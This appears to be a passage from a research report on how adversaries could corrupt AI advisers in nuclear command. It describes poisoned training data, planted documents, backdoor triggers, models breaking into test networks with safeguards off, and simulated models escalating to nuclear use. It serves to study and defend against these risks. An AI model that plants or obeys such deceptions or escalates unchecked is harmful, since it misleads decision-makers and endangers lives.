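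The main evidence from outside the laboratory concerns Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, and some researchers suspect they are meant to put false stories into the data chatbots use.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and published the results in March 2025. It asked about each story in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request of the kind someone spreading disinformation might make. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33 per cent of the 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to articles from the network.

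Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates in a study that the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* published later that year. When they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were doubtful. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for using many that invited a false answer. They found little sign of successful manipulation and, in their view, the chatbots cited such sites mainly because of data voids, or topics with few reliable sources.

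The lower figures probably better reflect what an ordinary user would see, while NewsGuard's figure indicates how chatbots respond when someone pushes them towards a story the network has promoted. Neither test shows that Pravda articles changed what a model learned in training. The links show that some chatbots found the articles by searching, and a chatbot that repeated a claim without a link could have got it from another Russian outlet.

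The explanation based on data voids is not very comforting in a nuclear crisis, because in the first hours there may be almost no reliable public reporting about, say, activity at a remote missile base. An attacker could publish several false reports about the base before anyone published a true one.

A false document is easier to discover than a backdoor, because a good tool cites sources that the analyst can open. But Hershkovitz points out that people and AI systems increasingly use the same reference works, including Wikipedia. Analysts who check an AI-written summary against Wikipedia may find the same planted claim there and mistake it for independent confirmation.

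An intelligence agency can limit searches to an approved collection, record the origin of each document and require support from unrelated sources. These precautions are sensible, but the agency cannot exclude everything its opponent writes, because speeches, state media and intercepted messages are part of the evidence about the opponent's intentions. The opponent can use any of them to mislead.

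### Manipulated sensor input

An attacker who alters what a camera, satellite or radar detects needs no access to the victim's computers, but does need to know how the victim's software will interpret the altered scene.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and image-recognition software read it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car. A person would still have recognised the stop sign. The researchers designed the stickers with full access to the software, which an attacker would not normally have with a military system.

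In 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* explained that developers can reduce this weakness by training software on deceptive examples, but that no complete solution was known. Published defences have often failed once other researchers examined them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on the same flawed approach. They defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

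An attacker has many opportunities to mislead software that labels satellite images, since it can paint its vehicles, cover them with netting or build dummy launchers. The analyst would see an ordinary picture with a wrong label. Someone who looked at the picture might catch the mistake, but the software is meant to handle more pictures than people can look at.

Missile warning is much harder to deceive, because the attacker would have to fool both the infrared and the radar sensors in the same way. Jamming a radar would be easier, but officers would see interference or a gap in coverage and know something was wrong.

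*A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports that much of the older automation in nuclear operations also follows hand-coded rules. Such software has no training data for an attacker to poison. It can still fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and an attacker who learned the rules could try to act in ways they don't cover.

### What isolation can and cannot stop

An attacker inside a network can change data after a sensor has collected it, and so does not need to disguise a missile. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, did something similar at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no direct connection to the internet, and the worm probably entered on removable drives or through infected contractors. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

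According to a 2013 analysis by the security researcher Ralph Langner, an early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure inside the centrifuges. The operators' screens therefore showed the plant running normally.

Stuxnet shows that a state can falsify data inside an isolated nuclear facility without the staff noticing for some time, but it is a weaker precedent for deceiving a national warning system. A centrifuge plant that is running well produces much the same readings hour after hour, so a short recording of them looks convincing when replayed. Warning data change constantly, and an attacker would have to keep the false data consistent across several command posts. The command posts showed different figures during the false alarm of June 1980, which helped to expose it.

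In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, revealed two years later that the malicious code had spread undetected through both unclassified and classified systems.

AI has since made skilled intrusion much easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, a model completed one of these ranges for the first time. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company in three of ten attempts.

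By December, models could compromise a much stronger network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, although the range's designers had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

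*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which models had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting with a connection to its network but no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Several conditions helped the attacking models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and disabled some Windows security features. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. However, the models worked alone, and AISI thought human guidance or a larger budget could improve their results.

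The range was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services. That is unusual for a business today but may be closer to a classified military network. The greater difference from such a network is that the models started out connected, which isolation is supposed to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that an attacker already inside a network could go further without a team of experts, but only weak evidence that it could get in.

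This ability is not limited to the countries that lead in AI. The House committees reported that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cited break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair weaknesses, but they have to do so before an attack.

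Network isolation protects better against some forms of corruption than others. It can stop an attacker from sending new instructions to a compromised model or checking whether the attack has worked. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the planted command downloaded a program from the internet, so it would have failed on an isolated network. But a backdoor that only changes what a model writes needs no outside connection. It can enter as part of an approved model, and its trigger can arrive in an ordinary intelligence report.

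Vetting has a similar gap, because an agency can check the documents it adds to a classified system but not every page that a commercial developer used in pretraining. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A model from any of these companies retains the effects of its earlier training, even on a government computer with no outside connection.

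Old equipment is harder to reach by these routes because much of it does not use machine learning or modern networks. However, the United States is replacing a good deal of this equipment, and old equipment does not protect against a false AI-written summary.

### Which entry points are easiest to reach

The preparation of intelligence summaries appears to be the most exposed of the three places where AI can enter the decision process. A summarising tool has to read outside material, some of which comes from the adversary. An attacker can therefore plant a false document without breaking into anything, and researchers have shown that a few documents can change an answer. Such tools are also likely to use commercial language models, which adds the risk of poisoned training data or a compromised supplier. The attacker would still have trouble predicting which documents the tool would select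 and how much weight it would give them.

Decision-support software is probably the second easiest target to reach. Software that ranks military options may use the same kinds of commercial models, but most of its inputs would be war plans, force reports and assessments from inside the government. An outsider would struggle to plant a document among them. It would be easier to corrupt an intelligence summary that the software then treats as fact. A direct attack would probably require an insider, a compromised supplier or a backdoor whose trigger the attacker could get into the data.

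Warning analysis appears the hardest to reach. Its data come from a few government sensors, its networks are among the most closely guarded, and corrupting a single feed would probably not be enough. Software that combined sensor readings with intelligence reports, as the Pentagon's proposed threat-synthesis engine would, could weaken this protection. A false report could not imitate a missile's heat or radar track, but it might change the confidence score the software gave to a real track.

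## Whether leaders and their staffs follow what machines tell them

Corrupted advice matters only if someone acts on it. In the early 1980s, a computer model may have deepened the Soviet leadership's fear of an American attack, but a Soviet duty officer refused to believe a computer that showed an attack under way.

### The Soviet model that scored the balance of power

In 1981 the Soviet KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. The KGB also had a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), which draws on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The report stayed secret until the National Security Archive (2015), a research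 group in Washington, won its release after 12 years.

VRYAN, a computer model the KGB developed in the 1970s, compared Soviet and American strength. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that assessing the balance accurately required such a model. About 200 employees updated its data, and the state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, which quotes the review, reports that the database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

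The model gave the combined power of the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70 to leave a margin. Below 40, they would consider the country dangerously inferior. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

The model's score measured relative strength, but KGB analysts treated it as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The score could not show whether anyone in Washington wanted a war. Because the model counted economic power, slow Soviet growth could bring the score closer to the danger line even if American plans had not changed.

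The human side of Operation RYAN had a different fault, in that KGB officers abroad sent alarming reports even when they did not believe them, because headquarters had asked for them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later described this in a book with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow had told the officers to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in government offices or a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he considered the exercise a waste of time but carried out his orders anyway.

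American analysts wrote in 1988 that VRYAN was part of an effort to collect data and analyse it by computer. The board did not know what the individual data elements were, so it is unclear how many of the officers' doubtful reports ended up in the model. But the officers' private scepticism did not protect the leadership, because they left it out of their reports.

The board was not entirely consistent about the model's influence. It thought that reliance on VRYAN was probably a major factor in Soviet leaders' fear of a surprise attack, but also wrote that how much the model influenced the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". The declassified text includes a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would strike first within a few weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model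 apparently had no connection to military operational plans.

The board suspected that top leaders found the model credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The model seemed scientific, reduced a confusing strategic balance to a number, and matched what they already feared. A separate CIA article adds that the leaders wanted RYAN's information more to know when to strike first than to prepare for retaliation.

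How frightened the Soviets were is still disputed. American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board disagreed, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the war scare was real. In March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the fear was genuine or propaganda, and the National Security Archive thinks it was both.

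The case is weak evidence that leaders obey computers, since nobody knows what the Politburo would have done at a score of 39. It is better evidence that leaders may accept a computer's answer when it supports what they already believe. An attacker would therefore find it easier to strengthen a rival's existing fear or complacency than to persuade it of something new.

### Why Petrov did not believe the computer

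On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer showed the launch of one American missile, gave the alert its highest reliability rating, and then showed four more launches. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

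Petrov gave his reasons in interviews with the *Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Radar operators had also seen no missiles, but he told the BBC that the rules required him to rely on the computer. He thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, and he was sure it was false only when nothing had happened after 23 minutes.

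The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* reports that over four decades, arms control scholars drew the same lesson from this, that humans should stay in the loop and have time to verify an alert. It argues that military AI is making that harder because newer systems are faster, more confident and more difficult to understand. Its claim that this is happening in all nine nuclear-armed states goes beyond the public evidence, which is thin for most of them.

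An attacker could try to remove some of Petrov's reasons for doubt. A faked attack could involve hundreds of missiles, and an officer would not distrust a system with years of good results the way Petrov distrusted a new one. The radar tracks that were missing in Petrov's case would be much harder to fake. Petrov's kind of scepticism is also less useful against false reassurance, because without an alarm to believe or doubt, an officer has no particular reason to ask questions.

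Petrov may not have been typical. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that a colleague trained to obey orders would have passed the warning on.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternatives.

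Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

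Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A leader who uses a chatbot but has never studied how one fails could easily be in the overconfident group.

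The experiment provides less evidence about real experts. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI in one scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The people at the top of the scale had plenty of exposure to AI, but few were specialists.

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison of who followed bad advice uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

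Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9 per cent for civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The second pair of figures is more relevant to an attacker, who would supply wrong advice on purpose.

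Participants rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. Both groups stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials, five times as often as civilians followed bad advice and more than 11 times as often as cadets did. Some of this may have been ordinary confidence in their first answer rather than distrust of AI. The cadets were better than civilians at resisting bad advice but no more willing to accept good advice.

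These results are mildly reassuring, because a military education may help people resist a machine's mistakes. But the cadets were students, the two surveys were three years apart, and the experiment could not show that training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, though the researchers took this into account.

The nuclear problem differs from the aircraft test in ways that probably help an attacker. Participants could see the evidence for themselves in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, but a president cannot check an adversary's intentions by looking at a picture. The test also could not detect errors of omission, so it provides no direct evidence about false reassurance.

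Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if it has no backdoor, but a backdoored model could also pass its tests and be trusted just as much.

A long record of accuracy can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An attacker who could wait would therefore do best to leave an AI adviser alone for years and corrupt it only during an important crisis.

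In real military accidents, crews have trusted machines both too little and too much. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that crews had learned to trust the system's largely automatic software.

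### Players who trusted people more

The Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 tabletop exercise suggests distrust of AI advice. Its players acted as national security advisers to the leader of a fictional country during a crisis involving four states. They decided whether to add AI to nuclear command systems, then dealt with software that combined streams of data, recommended decisions and selected targets. One round involved attacks on the decision-support software.

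The players trusted human sources more than machine sources. They asked how anyone could know whether an attacker had poisoned the data, and they worried most about a single system that combined several streams. Some pointed out that leaders have learned how much to doubt intelligence from human sources but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others warned that people may overestimate how accurate human sources are.

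Their distrust depended on the task. They had few objections to software for limiting casualties, but software that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial. They were also willing to leave the systems running during the crisis, partly to learn how well they worked. An official who doubts an AI adviser but leaves it running may still use it when time is short.

The exercise is weaker evidence than the experiments. It did not measure how much more the players trusted human sources, and its organisers thought the results would have been very different without the technical AI researchers who took part. Many officials would not know to ask about data poisoning.

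The findings may also differ because the exercise gave people time to discuss their doubts, while the experiment recorded what they did within seconds. In the aircraft test, civilians changed their answers in 12.1 per cent of trials with AI advice and 11.1 per cent with human advice. For cadets the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no sign that either group discounted advice because it came from a machine.

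Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the automated adviser in it gave only a one-word answer. Researchers have also studied how language models behave in simulated crises, but those studies do not show whether officers would follow the models' advice. Shanahan considers wargames and exercises crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

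### Epistemic capture

As well as labelling an aircraft, a language model can summarise the evidence, explain what it means and answer objections. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most advanced models therefore bring two separate dangers. The first is automation bias, which he described as undue confidence in machine outputs. The second is what he called "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious and potentially more dangerous.

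He mainly argued that the gravest AI risks to nuclear operations may come from AI that changes the information around commanders, speeds up their decisions, acts on their behalf and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving machines authority over weapons. Epistemic capture here appears to concern how people form their beliefs, while automation bias concerns how they treat a particular output.

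Suppose an AI adviser reports that a rival's missile units are on a routine exercise. An officer who has contrary satellite images but accepts the report without looking at them shows automation bias. A second officer may check the report carefully but use the same AI to choose the images, translate the intercepted messages and suggest other explanations, and so could still reach the AI's conclusion. This suggests that telling officers to be more sceptical would help the first much more than the second, who needs evidence selected without the AI.

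Research on political persuasion offers some indirect support for the concern. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. But people discussing politics in a study have little at stake and no staff to check the facts. Nobody knows whether experienced commanders would respond the same way.

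### Consulting a model or reading a briefing

AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves ever to follow a machine blindly against their own judgement, and that they would not let an AI decide even whom to nominate to the Supreme Court. This is a good argument about a leader who consults a model directly, because that leader knows where the advice came from, can ask for a second opinion, and can ignore it.

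This argument is less convincing when the model agrees with the leader, as VRYAN agreed with the Politburo. It also doesn't apply when the leader reads a briefing that a human analyst has based on a model's output. A leader who distrusts machines may still accept the briefing because it appears to contain a colleague's judgement. The preference for human sources that the tabletop players showed would then help the attacker, because a person's name on the briefing would make the false claim more credible.

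Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) explains that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it.

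American forces prepared to intercept a ship but called off the operation after officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war".

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the military command responsible for the region did not immediately comment. Nobody has suggested that an adversary caused the mistake, and the decision was about boarding a ship rather than using a nuclear weapon. But it is the closest known case to the danger Shanahan described. A model's error entered a human report, the report spread, and armed forces began to act on it without any leader deciding to trust an AI.

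The checks worked in the end. Officials had time to investigate before anyone boarded the ship, and the claim concerned a physical cargo. A false claim about a rival's intentions would be harder to disprove.

Before intelligence agencies had chatbots, they sometimes passed false claims to leaders. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Much of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whose claims had reached Washington through German intelligence. He later admitted inventing them. AI could make such failures more common, because one model can supply claims to many analysts.

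Readers also have less time to check each claim when there is more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Overwhelmed leaders would have to rely more on staff summaries, and staff who were also overloaded would have more reason to let AI write them.

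### Whether distrust of machines protects the reader

Leaders who distrust machines are poorly protected if they do not know that one contributed to the briefing. The protection has to come from the analyst who sees the model's output and can compare it with the original evidence. The West Point results suggest that trained people reject most wrong advice when they can check it. But Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental workload also encourage people to leave their judgement to the machine. An analyst who had to recheck everything would save little time by using such a system.

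A second reviewer helps only if they examine the evidence separately. Suppose each of two reviewers would accept 8.3 per cent of false claims, the rate estimated for the cadets. If their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent of false claims would get past both. But if the second reviewer saw only the first one's finished text, the rate might stay close to 8.3 per cent. Several layers of approval can therefore look like independent confirmation when only one person has checked the source.

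If officials disclosed their use of AI, as Shanahan proposes, leaders could direct their distrust of AI at the documents produced with it. Disclosure would work best if it identified which claims came from a model and which evidence a person had checked. A label on the whole briefing would be less useful, and leaders might stop noticing it once most briefings had one.

Disclosure could also make leaders too sceptical. If they rejected correct AI advice as often as the participants in the aircraft test did, an AI label could lead them to dismiss a true warning. The tabletop players similarly feared that people would distrust a system's correct advice and trust its mistakes.

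American commanders already worry about this kind of doubt. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, had warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. The false report about the Chinese ship had come from an analyst in his command a few months earlier.

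In its review of the Soviet war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised American analysts for giving Reagan a single confident explanation of Soviet behaviour in 1984 and explaining away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to present each plausible interpretation, with an estimate of how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. A leader who read such a briefing could see that the favoured explanation might be wrong without knowing whether a person or a machine had made a mistake. But this would offer little protection if analysts relied on the same corrupted AI adviser to write all the interpretations.

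## Whether the attacker could control what happens next

An attacker who gets false advice to a leader still needs the leader to make the mistake the attacker wants. The leader will compare the advice with other evidence and may suspect tampering. The leader may also respond in a way that leaves the attacker worse off than before.

### How suspicion changes an alarm

The numbers in this illustrative example do not describe any real warning system. Suppose that during a crisis a leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is attacking. An AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The system then reports an attack.

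Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that the alarm is true:

chance of attack = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an attack is under way in 1 per cent of the situations a warning system assesses, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other situations. In 100,000 situations there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give 99 false alarms in the other 99,000 situations. So 990 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 91 per cent, would be true.

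Now suppose the leader learns that the rival may have tampered with the software, and the staff think this adds two percentage points to the false-alarm rate. On that estimate, the system would give 2,079 false alarms instead of 99, and only 32 per cent of all its alarms would be true. The leader's confidence would fall this far even if the rival never managed to change the software.

If a radar that does not depend on the suspect software has the original error rates and also reports an attack, the chance of an attack rises above 99 per cent. A second reading that passes through the same corrupted software adds no evidence if one fault would produce both alarms. An officer who mistook that reading for independent confirmation would wrongly put the chance at about 96 per cent.

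| What the leader has | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| An alarm from a trusted system | 91% |
| An alarm from a system that may have been tampered with | 32% |
| The same alarm, and one from an independent sensor | Over 99% |
| The same alarm, and a second reading from the same corrupted software | 32% |
| An alarm from one trusted source, while another trusted source detects nothing | 9% |

In the last row, a radar that detects nothing cuts the estimated chance of an attack from 91 to 9 per cent, even if the leader fully trusts the corrupted system. This would make it harder for an attacker to cause a false alarm. The attacker would also have to wait for a crisis. On a quiet day, when the estimated chance of an attack might be one in a million, an alarm from the original system would raise it to only about 0.1 per cent.

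The situation in the same row helps an attacker who wants to give false reassurance. If a radar reports missiles but a trusted AI adviser finds no attack, the leader may again put the chance of an attack at 9 per cent when it should be 91. The attacker therefore doesn't have to hide the missiles from the radar. This works only while the tampering remains secret, because a leader who suspected that the attacker could suppress the adviser's alarms would ignore the lack of an alarm and go by the radar.

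Lost trust is easier to cause but harder to exploit. A leader may still act on a 32 per cent chance of nuclear attack. Discovering the tampering could also make an attack seem more likely, because a government that sabotages warning software might be preparing to strike. If the discovery raised the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 to 5 per cent, the next alarm would raise it to 71 per cent. If the discovery raised it to 18 per cent, the alarm would leave the leader as convinced of an attack as it would have before anyone suspected tampering. The attacker cannot know in advance whether the leader will become more sceptical of alarms or more afraid of an attack.

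An independent radar can settle much of the doubt about a missile warning, but not doubt about an intelligence summary.

### Language models in simulated crises

An attacker who wants an AI adviser to recommend a particular course of action also has to predict how the model will respond. Researchers have tested language models in many simulated crises, but without an attacker trying to corrupt them.

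In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Companies have since replaced these models several times.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. The game occasionally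 replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a smaller nuclear action into the largest one.

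Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on the next ordered a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional offensive from GPT-5.2's record.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing. At most, they reduced the violence. After one player took a nuclear action, anything from a threat to actual use, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

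These games are better evidence of how the models behave than of what advice a president would receive. The models played leaders, to whom Payne gave personalities, including one described as unpredictable, and no human could reject a move. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may account for some of the deadlines' apparent effect. The sample of 21 games is also too small to give precise rates.

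*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend what a state should do. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about the danger that country faced. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

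In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

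GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. Part of the difference is that a game with many turns offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's task was also a long contest against an opponent that kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues' task was a single multiple-choice question. An attacker who had seen only one set of results could badly misjudge what the same model would do in the other setting.

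Each model's answers also varied when a question was repeated. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72 per cent of the questions, and DeepSeek was the least, with 25 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers, so it is unclear whether a group of officials would have been more consistent. They also ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the options each time. A military tool could use a less random setting, and its answers would probably vary less. It would also have its own instructions and documents, and the researchers warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic model.

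### Whether variable advice is harder to steer

This variability makes it harder for an attacker to get the recommendation they want. Suppose that manipulated material makes a model give that recommendation 70 per cent of the time. If the staff ask five times, there is only a 17 per cent chance that all five answers will be the one the attacker wants. The staff would usually see different answers and have a reason to look at the evidence themselves. They could not conclude that someone had tampered with the model, though, because models that have not been tampered with also give different answers to the same question.

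The benchmark also suggests that an attacker who planted alarming language in a briefing would leave most of a model's recommendations unchanged. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the questions saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

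The country being advised made a bigger difference. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies. An attacker cannot change which country the adviser serves, so it would have to test its deceptions with that country in mind, preferably on a copy of the actual tool.

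An ultimatum might influence an AI adviser more than any planted document, judging by GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, and a rival can issue one without hacking anything. But the deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, which is the opposite of what most attackers would want. Payne's games also give an attacker no reason to expect an AI adviser to recommend surrender, because the models did not make even symbolic concessions.

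A backdoor could be more precise, because it ties a chosen output to a trigger. However, in the experiment with poisoned agents described earlier, an attack counted as successful if the planted command appeared once in 32 attempts. That could be enough to break into a computer, where an attacker can keep trying, but it would not be enough to deceive a president who receives one briefing.

An attacker that only wants contradictory advice has a much easier job, since it can add to existing disagreement. But if a tool regularly contradicts itself, its users may learn to give it little weight before any attacker interferes.

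### An advantage that nobody can reveal

Even an attacker with reliable access would have trouble turning it into political pressure. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016; journal version 2017) explains why in the case of secret cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The paper predates large language models, but its reasoning also applies to AI advisers.

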